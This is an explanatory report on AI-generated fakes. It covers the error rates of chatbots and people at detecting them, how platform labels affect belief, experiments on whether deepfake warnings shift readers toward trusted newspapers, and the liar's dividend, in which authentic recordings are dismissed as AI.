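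These error rates make a verdict of "AI-made" much more informative than a verdict of "real". If 20% of the pictures a person asks about are fakes, Gemini 3.8 Flash is right about 90% of the time when it calls a picture AI-made, but a picture it calls real still has a 9% chance of being fake. The four models that Tan and colleagues tested never misjudged any of the 200 authentic photographs, but on average caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one strong generator. If all the fakes came from that generator, a verdict of "real" would lower the chance that a picture is fake only from 20% to 19%.

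Asking another chatbot adds little, because the models in Tan and colleagues' study tended to make the same mistakes. People's mistakes were largely unrelated to the models', so a careful check by a person could add more.

Chatbots detect more fakes when they can see the whole post. Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested 126 of the fakes both with the surrounding text or app interface and with it cropped out. Gemini 3.8 Flash detected 78% of the full versions and 60% of the cropped ones, and GPT-5.6 detected 62% and 34%. A caption or visible watermark can reveal that an image is fake. The comparison included only fakes, so it can't show whether a suspicious caption would also lead a model to label an authentic photograph as fake.

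Video checks depend heavily on watermarks as well. In January 2026, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), of the news-rating company NewsGuard, reported testing three chatbots on clips from OpenAI's video generator Sora. Without watermarks, Grok failed to identify 95% of the clips as AI-made, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. With Sora's logo left on, the failure rates fell to 30%, 7.5% and zero, according to NewsGuard's *AI Fools Itself*. The logo is easy to remove, so the check works best on clips whose makers aren't trying to deceive anyone.

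Full Fact tested chatbots on claims its reporters were about to debunk. Over five months in 2026 it recorded 39 major errors by several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. In more than a dozen, a chatbot said that an AI-made or edited image or video was real, including a picture of Earth supposedly taken on the Artemis II Moon mission. In another error, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that authentic footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and it repeated this after Full Fact published its article. Full Fact mainly checks false claims, so the chatbots had few chances to mistake authentic material for fake.

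The charity didn't say how many questions it had asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from its count. Google and OpenAI objected that the charity had used developer access, which differs from the products most people use. Google said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

In several cases the chatbots switched to the right answer after Full Fact published an article, and some cited it. Chatbots may therefore be right mainly because someone else has already checked the claim. If so, they will be weakest in the first hours after an event, when a fake spreads fastest and people most want to know. Yet speed is their main attraction. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok's median reply took 59 seconds, while the median Community Note that X displayed appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok.

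### Labels, credits and what a missing label means

Many people don't look beyond the post, and rely on what the platform or the uploader has attached to it. A label is useful if viewers understand what it covers. An AI label describes how a picture was made, not whether the claim beside it is true, but viewers often confuse the two.

This confusion probably explains why belief in false claims with human-made pictures rose in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. Those pictures were correctly unlabelled, and people apparently took the missing label as a sign that the claim was true too.

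Platforms also make labelling mistakes, so Höltervennhoff and colleagues included AI images without a label and human-made images with one. Belief in unlabelled fakes rose in the German Instagram experiment, and an earlier experiment cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that misinformation labels attached maliciously can make authentic content less credible.

A missing label is weak evidence that a picture is a photograph. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an audit in which Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard markers of AI origin. They had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified. If 20% of the pictures in a feed are AI-made, and the platform labels a third of those and never labels a photograph by mistake, a missing label lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 20% to about 14%.

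Honest uploaders also have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. *Unspectacular Feed* cites 13 experiments in which people who disclosed this were trusted less as a result. If candid people lose trust and deceivers don't, labels will tend to appear on the least harmful content.

*Unspectacular Feed* describes a credit system meant to reward creators for being open about their use of AI. Creators record which parts of a picture AI made, how and why, and build up a public history of these disclosures. Fifteen creators and 15 viewers tried it with posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Viewers used the credits and histories to judge uploaders, but approving of the disclosure didn't consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed. That is sensible, because an honest account of how someone made a picture doesn't establish that the event happened. A long record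 takes more effort to fake than a single label, but with so few people, the study can't show whether credits make viewers' judgements more accurate.

*Unspectacular Feed* reviews an experiment in which detailed disclosures of how a newsroom had used AI made readers check sources more, although they reported less trust in the news.

A reassuring cue may make people check less. Erscoi and Kinnunen attached the words "This originates from a verified source" to a random half of their audio trials, so the label carried no information about whether a clip was real. It had no overall effect on accuracy, but people spent an average of 32 seconds less on labelled clips. They were also more likely to add a mark and then delete it, perhaps because the label made them doubt what they had heard. Participants had been told to listen for fakes, so the label might have more influence on people who aren't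 expecting any.

### When a check is worth making

People can't check everything, and most posts aren't worth checking. Let q be the chance that an item is fake, A the loss from believing it if it is fake, and B the loss from rejecting it if it is authentic. Someone who doesn't check faces an expected loss of qA from believing the item or (1−q)B from rejecting it, and will choose the smaller. A check that always gives the right answer is worth making when C, the value of the time, effort and money it takes, is below that smaller loss.

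Real checks also make mistakes. If a check misses a share m of fakes and wrongly rejects a share w of authentic items, someone who follows its verdicts still has an expected loss of qmA + (1−q)wB. The check is then worth making when:

C < min[qA, (1−q)B] − [qmA + (1−q)wB]

Suppose a commuter sees a post with a photograph of a flooded station entrance and thinks there is a 20% chance it is fake. Believing a fake would waste 40 minutes on a detour, and ignoring an authentic warning would waste 60 minutes. The commuter could spend one minute asking a chatbot, which has the average error rates that Yu, Zhang and colleagues measured, or two minutes checking the rail operator's website, which in this example is always right.

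| What the commuter does | Expected loss, including the time spent checking |
|---|---|
| Ignores the post | 48 minutes |
| Believes the post | 8 minutes |
| Asks a chatbot about the picture | 7.5 minutes |
| Looks at the operator's website | 2 minutes |

Asking the chatbot saves only half a minute compared with believing the post, because the chatbot misses nearly half of the fakes and sometimes rejects authentic warnings. Checking the website takes twice as long but saves six minutes. If the post had shown a celebrity's new haircut, it would have been best to scroll on without checking.

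### Giving up

Some people stop checking even when checking would help them. Liu, Wang and Luo (2025), in *When seeing is not believing*, ran two experiments with 1,826 participants on self-efficacy (people's confidence in their own ability) and cynicism about information. Reporterzy.info's *Deepfake Blurs Truth and Falsehood* describes the problem they studied as fatigue, in which people lose confidence that they can tell what is authentic and become cynical.

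Cynicism is an attitude, so it doesn't prove that people check less, but it could plausibly lead them to. Someone who has repeatedly failed to spot fakes by eye may conclude that the truth can't be found. In the formula, they overestimate m and w, the errors a check would make, and so expect to gain nothing from checking. The audio experiment suggests they are right that examining a clip more closely wouldn't help, but they are wrong to assume that the operator's website would be no better.

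Too much confidence can also keep people from checking, because a person who feels sure has no reason to look anything up. Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners were fairly sure of their answers while missing most of the synthetic speech. Encouraging people to trust their own judgment would therefore be a poor way to reduce cynicism. Showing them that a two-minute search often works would probably help more.

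Blanket distrust can also sustain itself. If the commuter believed that 98% of such posts were fake, they would expect to lose only 1.2 minutes on average by ignoring one, less than the two minutes it takes to check the website. They would stop checking and never find out that most of the warnings were authentic.

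## Whether people move to sources they trust

Checking posts one at a time is tiring, and people can get much of the benefit by mostly reading an outlet that checks its own material. If fakes push people to do this, newspapers and broadcasters with good records should gain readers and viewers as synthetic media spreads. In the best test so far, a reminder of how hard fakes are to spot made readers of a German newspaper trust the paper slightly less and use it slightly more.

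### A quiz for newspaper readers

The Süddeutsche Zeitung is Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper and had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. Filipe Campante, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, had been reading about deepfakes before the 2024 American election and wondered whether they might help papers like this one. In an interview quoted in beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes*, he said that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable".

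Campante and three colleagues, one of them a data scientist at the newspaper, tested the idea on its readers between 25 February and 9 March 2025. They reported the first results in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025). In July 2026 they presented fuller results, including a follow-up survey, in slides under the same title (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026).

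The newspaper emailed its subscribers and showed a pop-up to 1% of its website visitors. 17,199 people took one of two quizzes, assigned at random. One quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked which picture in each pair was made by AI, with "left", "right", "both" and "none" as the possible answers. The other showed similar pairs of authentic photographs and asked which countries they were taken in.

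Readers got 88% of the country questions right and 28% of the AI questions. Guessing among the four answers would give 25%. More than a third of those who took the AI quiz got no questions right, and about one in 40 got all three right. Readers rated the AI quiz 4.7 out of 6 for difficulty and the country quiz 1.5.

The newspaper then asked everyone about misinformation and trust. On misinformation, it told readers that disinformation is now easy to make and deceptively realistic, and asked how much of a problem they thought that was. People who had taken the AI quiz were more concerned by about 0.3 standard deviations, or only about a fifth of a point, because concern was already near the maximum in the control group, at 5.5 out of 6.

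Trust fell for every outlet and platform measured, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung, public television, the tabloid *Bild*, Instagram, TikTok and X. The fall was 0.1 standard deviations in the 2025 paper and 0.05 in the 2026 slides, but these figures probably describe the same result. Trust in each outlet fell by about 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations. Average trust across six outlets varies less from person to person, so a drop of the same size is a larger fraction of its standard deviation.

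The drop was tiny in absolute terms. The control group's trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung was 2.91 on a scale that ends at 3, and the quiz lowered it by 0.02, equivalent to one reader in 50 moving down one point. Trust in Instagram fell by 0.05 from 0.76. The quiz therefore lowered readers' trust in every source slightly but did not teach them which sources deserve trust, since they already had strong views about that.

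### What readers did afterwards

For about 6,000 of the quiz-takers, the newspaper could link survey answers to reading habits and subscriptions. In the first three days, those who had taken the AI quiz made about 2.5% more daily visits to its pages than those who had taken the country quiz. The difference soon shrank, but a gap in subscriptions opened as it did:

| Time since the quiz | Difference made by the AI quiz |
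|---|---|
| Days 1–5 | 1.8% more visits a day |
| Days 6–10 | 1.4% more visits a day |
| Days 11–15 | 1.1% more visits a day |
| Days 16–20 | 0.7% more visits a day |
| 2 months | 0.4 points more still subscribed |
| 3 months | 0.7 points more still subscribed |
| 4 months | 0.8 points more still subscribed |
| 5 months | 1.2 points more still subscribed |

The figures for visits after the fifth day and for subscriptions at two months could easily be due to chance. The 2025 paper and the headline of the slides give the five-month gain as 1.1 points rather than 1.2.

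Only about 3.5% of all these subscribers had cancelled by then, so a 1.2-point gain in retention cut cancellations by nearly a third. The team followed 6,158 subscribers, so roughly 125 in the control group must have cancelled, compared with about 90 among those who took the AI quiz, a difference of only about 35 readers. If the quiz did nothing, a gap that size would appear by chance about once in a hundred experiments, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that it reduced cancellations.

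The extra visits went to politics and economics and none went to sport, as one would expect if people were looking for reliable information. Readers didn't click on more articles about AI, so the quiz hadn't just made them curious about the technology. The result hardly changed when the team removed visits to the newspaper's survey pages, in case people had enjoyed the quiz and come back for another.

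Nearly all the extra visits came from heavy readers, who already made more than 11 a day. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, made no more visits than before, but the estimate for them is too imprecise to show that their percentage response was smaller. People with little previous interest in politics seemed to respond more than those with a lot. This evidence is weaker because the study's registered plan, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), listed comparisons of heavy and light users, subscribers and others, and high and low scorers, but none by interest in politics.

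### How far the result reaches

Subscribers made up 94% of the quiz-takers, and nearly half of all participants were over 60. They rated their trust in TikTok at 0.26 out of 3 and their trust in their own newspaper at nearly 3. Most already subscribed to a source they trusted, so the experiment mainly tests whether fear of fakes makes them less likely to leave. It can't show whether somebody who gets news from TikTok would start paying for a newspaper.

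The newspaper also recorded only what people did on its own pages, so the experiment can't show whether subscribers who read more articles after the quiz spent less time elsewhere, such as on Instagram.

Some of the effect may have come from failing a quiz rather than from learning about AI, because the AI quiz was far harder than the country quiz. Among people in the control group, Campante and colleagues found no difference in visits or cancellations between those who found the country quiz hard and those who found it easy. This is some evidence against that explanation, but few people found the country quiz hard, and they weren't chosen at random.

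The result may also have depended on who sent the quiz. The Süddeutsche Zeitung advertises itself with the slogan "The truth cannot be generated. Only investigated." Both groups got a quiz from the newspaper, but only the AI quiz was about a problem the newspaper claims to solve, so it may have worked as advertising. If a television report or a friend had warned the same subscribers about deepfakes, they might not have thought of their newspaper.

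The follow-up survey adds to the doubts about how long the effect lasts. In February 2026 the team surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found that the two groups no longer differed in concern about misinformation or in trust in any outlet. The sample was large enough to rule out a difference close to the original 0.3 standard deviations. The survey is less informative about trust in the newspaper, because respondents rated it 2.997 out of 3 on average, which leaves almost no room for a difference.

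The quiz made people worried for a while, led them to turn to the newspaper more often for perhaps a week, and seems to have kept some of them subscribed for months. Oddly, the most lasting effect is on the decision people make least often. Readers may think about cancelling only once or twice a year, and the memory of having failed the quiz may tip a close decision long after it has stopped affecting daily habits. Or chance may have made the retention effect look larger than it is.

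### Why use can rise while trust falls

Campante and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Readers want accurate information, and each outlet gives them a noisy signal of the truth. Demand for an outlet falls as its noise rises. AI fakes add noise, Δ, to everything, but a trustworthy outlet can keep some of it out by checking pictures before it prints them. Its noise therefore rises by only αΔ, where α lies between 0 and 1. Its signal gets worse, so trust in it falls, but the alternatives get worse by more.

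Suppose a reader follows a newspaper and a social media feed, and gives each a weight according to how accurate it is. The usual rule in statistics is to weight a source by one divided by the variance of its errors. Let the newspaper's variance be 1 and the feed's be 2, and let fakes then add 2 to the feed:

| | Newspaper's variance | Feed's variance | Weight on the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fakes | 1 | 2 | 67% |
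| After, if the newspaper keeps out three quarters of the noise (α = 0.25) | 1.5 | 4 | 73% |
| After, if it keeps out none (α = 1) | 3 | 4 | 57% |

In the middle row, the reader trusts the newspaper less than before but relies on it more. In the last row, the newspaper is fooled as easily as everyone else, and the reader relies on it less. It loses its advantage because the same amount of new noise does proportionally more damage to a source that used to be clean. In this example, the newspaper has to keep out at least half of the noise to hold its share, so checking slightly better than social media does would not be enough.

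The reader in the middle row is also worse informed overall. The variance of the estimate from combining the two sources rises from 0.67 before the fakes to 1.09 after them. News as a whole has become less useful, so the model allows for a third response besides moving to a trusted outlet or staying with the feed. Some people may decide that news isn't worth their time and follow it less.

The argument has two extensions. If outlets can pay to keep noise out, better outlets will spend more on it, and if outlets can set their own prices, trustworthy ones will be able to charge more. The experiment didn't support the second prediction, because the AI quiz didn't change the average amount readers told the newspaper they would be willing to pay.

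### A larger trial

*Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) describes a second experiment by the same team that could settle several of these questions. In September 2025, the team randomly assigned about 150,000 Süddeutsche Zeitung subscribers to three groups. One group was emailed an article on how to spot deepfake videos, including a quiz that explained after each question what to look for. Another was emailed a different article from the newspaper, and the third got no email.

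This design can separate the effect of the message from the effect of hearing from the newspaper at all. It also teaches people to spot fakes, whereas the first quiz mostly showed them that they couldn't. If confidence matters, the two could affect readers quite differently, because someone who learns to spot fakes might feel less need for a newspaper to do it for them.

The AEA RCT Registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results, and the July 2026 slides don't mention it. The first plan was for about 100,000 subscribers. With 50,000 people in each group, an effect of 1.2 points on cancellations would be easy to detect if everyone read the article. But many people ignore emails from newspapers. If only one in ten opened this one, the difference between the full groups would shrink to about 0.12 points, roughly the size of the expected random variation. A null result could then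 mean that the article has no effect or that hardly anybody read it.

### When readers doubt the newspaper's own pictures

The model works only if readers notice that a trustworthy outlet keeps fakes out. If they suspect its photographs as much as other outlets', its careful checking brings it no extra demand. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) found a good deal of this suspicion among 2,870 British adults.

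All participants in that experiment read the same real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Some saw it with the original agency photograph and others with a closely matched picture generated by DALL·E. Half of each group saw a credit line naming the photographer or the AI tool. Participants chose whether to receive the site's weekly newsletter before answering whether they thought AI had made the picture.

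| Picture shown | Took it for AI-made | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic photo, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Authentic photo with credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI picture, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI picture with label | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Almost half of the people who saw an authentic photograph thought it was AI-made, about the same share as among those who saw the AI picture without a label. Even when the caption said that DALL·E had created the picture, only about half said afterwards that it was AI-made. They spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so most of them probably read the article and paid little attention to the caption. The question also had no "unsure" option, so people without an opinion had to choose one answer or the other.

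Demand for the newsletter barely differed between the four groups, but it differed more by what people believed about the picture. Those who thought AI had made it were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter and rated the site as less accurate and trustworthy, whether or not they were right. If that belief caused the gap in demand, the site lost nearly five percentage points of demand among people who saw its uncredited authentic photograph, because 47% of them wrongly thought it was synthetic.

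Adena and colleagues describe this as beliefs driving behaviour, but the evidence for that direction is limited because they assigned the pictures at random and only measured the beliefs. Dislike of a news site could explain both answers, since someone who already thinks poorly of it will be less likely to want its newsletter and may also be quicker to suspect it of using AI pictures.

To get around this, the team used the label on the AI picture, the only thing in the experiment that shifted beliefs at random. People whom the label pushed towards believing the picture was AI-made rated the site lower, a statistically significant result. They also seemed to want the newsletter less, but the estimate was too imprecise to conclude much. The method assumes that the label affects opinions only through what people believe about the picture. One participant took the label as a sign that AI had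 written the whole article, which breaks that assumption.

If even part of the 10-point gap is causal, a warning about fakes can hurt a good outlet in a way that Campante and colleagues' quiz hardly detected. Süddeutsche Zeitung subscribers know the newspaper well, and many have read it for decades, whereas most British participants were judging a site from a single article. A warning may send people back to an outlet they know but make them suspicious of a good one they have just come across.

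The effect of a warning probably also depends on what it blames. The coverage in Thorson's experiments blamed social media, and trust in print rose. The Süddeutsche Zeitung quiz blamed no particular source. It showed readers that they couldn't tell AI pictures from photographs, a problem that applies to newspapers as much as to Instagram, and trust fell everywhere. Thorson measured trust but not reading habits, so it is unclear whether the people who trusted print more went on to read more of it.

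### What people do across 48 countries

Outside experiments, people have on the whole been moving away from news organisations and towards social media and video platforms. The Reuters Institute's *Platforms overtake publishers to become the leading sources of news globally* (2026) summarises its annual survey of news habits, which 97,520 people in 48 countries and territories answered in early 2026. Only 37% said they trusted most news most of the time, the lowest share since the question was first asked in 2015. For the first time, more people got news each week from social media and video platforms (54%) than from news organisations' own websites and apps (51%) or from television.

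In 2021, weekly use was 64% for television, 63% for news sites and 56% for the platforms, according to Press Gazette. Use of all three has since dropped, but the platforms lost the least and have overtaken the other two. But the share of people who call social media and video platforms their main source of news rose from 22% to 30% in those five years.

Most people rate these platforms as worse than the sources they are leaving. The Reuters Institute calls it an apparent paradox that people use platforms more while worrying more about misinformation and the platforms' effects on society. If worry about fakes mainly decided where people get their news, platform use should have fallen.

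The survey and the experiment are compatible, partly because they cover different people. Across the 20 countries where the Reuters Institute tracks payment, 17% of people pay for online news. At that rate, a town of 1,000 adults would have 170 subscribers, and an effect like the one in Germany would keep about two more of them for five months, too few for a town newspaper to notice. Going by the international averages, 120 fewer people in the same town would use news sites weekly than in 2021, a drop the newspaper would notice.

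Among people who follow news-focused creators, such as journalists with their own YouTube channels, 60% also get online news outside social media each week, compared with 51% of people overall. Creators seem to supplement other news sources for people already interested in news. Only 3% of people say that creators meet all their news needs.

The trust figure also needs care, because the question is about news in general and people may answer it with their whole feed in mind. Someone who sees more rubbish every year could report less trust in "most news" and as much trust as ever in the evening bulletin. The Reuters Institute found that trust in most individual news brands held up in most countries, and Jim Egan, the lead author, thinks people still largely trust the outlets they know best. That fits the model rather well. The flat figure for payment also fits, but less well, because a large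 shift towards trusted outlets should have raised it.

There are exceptions in the United States, where only 25% of people trust most news. Trust in CBS News and Fox News fell by 10 points in one year, and trust in CNN fell by six. Political conflict is a more likely reason for such large drops than synthetic media, since they didn't come from people leaving anonymous clips for well-known brands. Among right-leaning Americans, 15% trust the news.

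### How much of the trend comes from AI

People probably don't move much toward sources they trust. Convincing AI tools reached nearly every country at about the same time, but trust didn't fall in 19 of the 48 countries. It dropped by 10 points in the Philippines, nine in Ireland and eight in Thailand, Peru and Poland. In Germany, where the quiz took place, trust was steady at 46%, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing* (2026). Even so, the share of Germans who call social media their main news source rose by four points to 18% in a year, and 36% now get some news there.

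Other explanations are easier to find. People have moved from reading news to watching it on platforms. The share who watch news videos there has risen by 14 points since 2021, to 69%, while the share who watch them on publishers' sites has fallen by 10 points, to 23%. People tend to find creators more entertaining, easier to understand and more relatable than traditional outlets, though they rate creators lower on trust and impartiality. More than half of people aged 18 to 24 have never regularly read a newspaper, so they have no such habit to return to when something worries them.

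Most of those surveyed also thought the media were doing a poor job on major stories such as inflation, migration and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. For them, "sources I trust" may not include newspapers, and a warning about deepfakes would give them little reason to go back to them.

AI might still slow the decline of some outlets or speed up that of others, but a yearly survey can't separate that effect from other causes. The Reuters Institute warns that changes of two points or less within a single country are probably noise. In India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, its survey reached mainly younger English-speakers. It surveys people online in every country, so it misses those least exposed to online fakes.

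### A channel that people did abandon

People sometimes give up on a channel when too much of what arrives through it is fraudulent, and the telephone is the clearest case. In a July 2020 Pew Research Center survey, eight in ten American adults said they generally didn't answer their mobile phone when an unknown number called. Most of them would listen to a voicemail, but 14% of all adults ignored voicemails too. Cheap voice cloning came later, so ordinary sales calls and scams were enough to cause this.

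Ignoring calls from unknown numbers makes sense because people have almost no evidence of who is calling before they pick up. If most such calls are unwanted, the best policy is to ignore them all and let the few callers who matter leave a message. People still use the phone, but they apply a separate threshold to each caller. They answer numbers they know, and voicemail lets them reconsider the others with little effort.

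A social media feed lacks most of the features that make it easy to screen phone calls. Phones show the name of a saved contact before anyone answers, whereas a feed puts a news agency's footage and a stranger's clip in the same column. An unwanted call is annoying straight away, but a fake video is often fun to watch, and most people who believe one never suffer for it. People may need to lose something themselves before they leave a channel. That would explain why surveys find widespread worry about fakes on social media but little sign that people leave because of them.

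People who abandon a channel also shut out honest strangers. Pew asked its question in a survey about contact tracing, in which health workers phoned people who might have caught Covid-19. The tracers needed people to answer calls from numbers that hardly anyone recognised.

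## When doubt is turned against authentic evidence

People who had learned to ignore calls from strangers didn't set out to hinder contact tracers, but public doubt can also help someone with something to hide. In 2019 the American legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron pointed out that once people know convincing fakes exist, anyone caught by an authentic recording can call it a fake. They called the benefit of doing this the *liar's dividend*.

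Suppose a phone video shows a mayor taking cash from a builder, and the mayor says AI made it. Voters know that AI can make such videos, so the claim isn't absurd, and most of them can't test it. The claim helps even if it only makes some people who were about to turn against the mayor unsure, because people are reluctant to punish someone for something that may not have happened. It also gives the mayor's supporters a respectable reason to ignore the video. The person who filmed it now has to find the original file, a second witness or an expert, and the public may have lost interest by then.

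This harms voters, the builder's honest competitors and the person who took the risk of filming. It also harms the next politician who appears in an actual deepfake, because a truthful denial will sound just like the mayor's lie.

In the laboratory, general warnings about deepfakes make people doubt all clips, including authentic ones. A speaker who calls a recording fake directs that doubt at the one recording they want people to reject. Politicians try this. *CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-made political video, cites a September 2025 Associated Press report on a video of items thrown from the White House. Donald Trump said the video was AI after his own team had indicated it was real.

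### Calling a scandal fake news

The main evidence that such denials work comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five online experiments run with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about one of four real scandals in which a politician had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Two of the politicians were Democrats and two were Republicans, and none was still in office or running for it.

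In two of the experiments, a random half of the participants watched a clip of the remark and the other half read a transcript of the same clip. Some then saw no response from the politician. Others read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician claimed that the story was misinformation. One version said in effect that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. Compared with silence, the claims changed support by these amounts, in standard deviations:

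| Claim | Transcript, 2021 | Transcript, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Opponents are behind this | +0.15 | +0.21 | No clear effect | +0.14 |

In the 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read the transcript and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either claim. That is a large drop after one short statement, though no reporter or rival disputed it, as they would in a real scandal.

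The claims also raised support among people from both parties. Blaming opponents raised it by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people from the other party. Neither claim lowered trust in the media compared with silence.

Whether people believed the denials is less clear. When Schiff and colleagues asked directly whether the politician "really said" the words, 44% of people who saw no response agreed, compared with 35% or 36% of those who read a denial. The other experiments used vaguer questions about belief and mostly detected no change. Some of the extra support may have come from people who liked seeing a politician fight back.

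Denials did much worse against video than against written stories, probably because people think video is harder to fake. But the denials were also worded differently, which may explain some of the gap. A politician who denies a written story only has to say that it is untrue, while one who denies a video has to claim that somebody fabricated it, which is less plausible.

Denials worked against video in only one of the four comparisons, in November 2022. By then, only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021, so growing awareness may have made the denials more believable. But the later experiment also took place just after an election, when people may have been more willing to blame the other side, and it recruited from a different survey panel.

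### A newer test with video

The closest thing to a replication since then is a small study by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. They showed 182 people in Germany an authentic clip of an American state politician slurring a speech, and told them to imagine seeing it online with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or said the clip was a deepfake.

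People who read the claim that the clip was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership ability 1.22 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference of about one standard deviation. They were also more inclined to think the clip had been manipulated, by 0.94 points on another seven-point scale. Grohmann and colleagues conclude that the liar's dividend does extend to video.

That conclusion depends on the comparison with an apology. Apologising confirms the accusation, which is damaging when the accusation is of being drunk at work, so a denial could do better than an apology but no better than silence. The experiment did not include a politician who stayed silent. In the researchers' own analysis, the belief that the clip was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the gap in leadership ratings, and most of the rest may reflect the damage done by confessing.

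Participants seem to have brought considerable doubt with them. Even those who had read the politician's apology rated one of the two clips 4.09 on average, where 4 meant "undecided" about whether it had been manipulated. They had read a definition of deepfakes just before answering, which may have made them more suspicious.

The participants were mostly students, had an average age of 30 and couldn't vote for either politician. They took part in early 2024, before realistic AI video was widely available. A large experiment run today that compares silence, an ordinary denial and a claim that the evidence is a deepfake would be much more informative.

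### Whose recordings people doubt

The politicians in these experiments were retired or unknown to the participants, who had much less at stake than people in a war. Since April 2023, Sudan's army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by a general known as Hemedti. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) compared how people on X replied to a fake recording from the war and to an authentic recording that a politician had called fake.

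Mohamed collected the most-liked replies to two posts, one about a fake recording and one about an authentic recording, and judged whether the people replying trusted each post. The fake was an AI-made recording in which Burhan seemed to order attacks on civilians. An Israeli news presenter posted it as authentic in March 2024. The authentic recording was a leaked conversation that embarrassed the politician Mubarak Ardol, who claimed on X in July 2023 that AI had made it.

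| | Post presenting the fake as authentic | Post calling the authentic recording AI |
|---|---|---|
| Replies coded | 106 | 105 |
| Distrusted the post | 82.1% | 91.4% |
| Trusted the post | 9.4% | 1.9% |
| Most common reason for distrust | Distrust of the source (37% of reasons) | Disbelief that AI had made it (35%) |

The crowd seems to have been right both times, and Ardol gained almost nothing from his lie. But only 10.3% of the reasons for rejecting the fake concerned AI or fabrication. People also objected to the presenter and his motives, corrected facts in his caption or declared their support for the army. Another 16% of the reasons came from people who believed the recording was real and defended what they heard in it, for example by arguing that the army needed the buildings. They had been fooled, but they are included in the 82% because Mohamed counted any reply that rejected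 either the recording or the story around it.

Some people rejected Ardol's claim because the recording had overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang that they thought AI couldn't produce in 2023. That was a sensible argument then, but it gets weaker as voice cloning improves. Others thought Ardol wasn't important enough for anyone to fake.

People were less likely to believe authentic footage when they had a reason to dislike what it showed. Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army spread a rumour that Hemedti was dead and that later videos of him were AI-generated. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, surveyed people about the rumour. Of the 378 who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing it, 47.4% thought the video was fake or weren't sure. A third of all respondents had been happy to hear the rumour of his death.

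This fits Hugo Mercier's view that people mainly reject what contradicts their beliefs. It would also mean that a liar needs a friendly audience more than a convincing story. The American experiments suggest a weaker version, since denials also won over some of the politician's opponents.

The evidence from Sudan is only suggestive, however. About 100 replies to each of two posts can't show what Sudanese people in general think, and the most-liked replies show what the most vocal group on X approved of. Mohamed had to infer whether the people replying believed a recording and why, because nobody had asked them, and no second person coded the replies independently. A reply could also count towards up to three reasons, so the 10.3% is a share of reasons, not of people. Someone who insulted the presenter may also have noticed that the voice sounded artificial but not mentioned it.

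### Proving that a video is authentic

The best-documented recent case of people calling authentic footage AI is a press conference that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, gave on 12 March 2026, during the war with Iran. In one frame, the light on his palm made it look as if he had a sixth finger, and people online took this as a sign that the video was AI-generated and that he was dead. Tuquero's fact-check, *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference*, rejected the claim. But Grok's replies to X users the next day described the hand as clearly having six fingers, according to BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site.

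Three days after the press conference, Netanyahu posted a video of himself drinking coffee at a café near Jerusalem. He joked about the rumour and spread the fingers of both hands for viewers to count. Reuters reported that the café had confirmed the visit and supplied photographs and surveillance footage from that day, according to The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026). PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, matched the beams and shelves in the video to earlier pictures of the café.

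People still doubted the video. Some asked why the cup stayed full after a big sip, and others compared Netanyahu's ears with older photographs. Detection software didn't settle the matter. PolitiFact reports that GetReal Security, a deepfake detection company, found no sign of AI, while two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results. *«Είναι AI»* (Βλαχάκης, 2026), a Greek article on the liar's dividend, reports that another detector rated the authentic video "96.9% AI".

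Netanyahu posted these videos to show that he was alive, but the audience's doubt hurt him, and each new video gave doubters more details to question. This isn't a liar's dividend in Chesney and Citron's sense, because he was not using doubt to escape blame. Outside evidence, such as the café's own cameras, was far more useful than examining the clip. It is unknown how many people believed the rumour, because a few very active accounts can make doubt look widespread.

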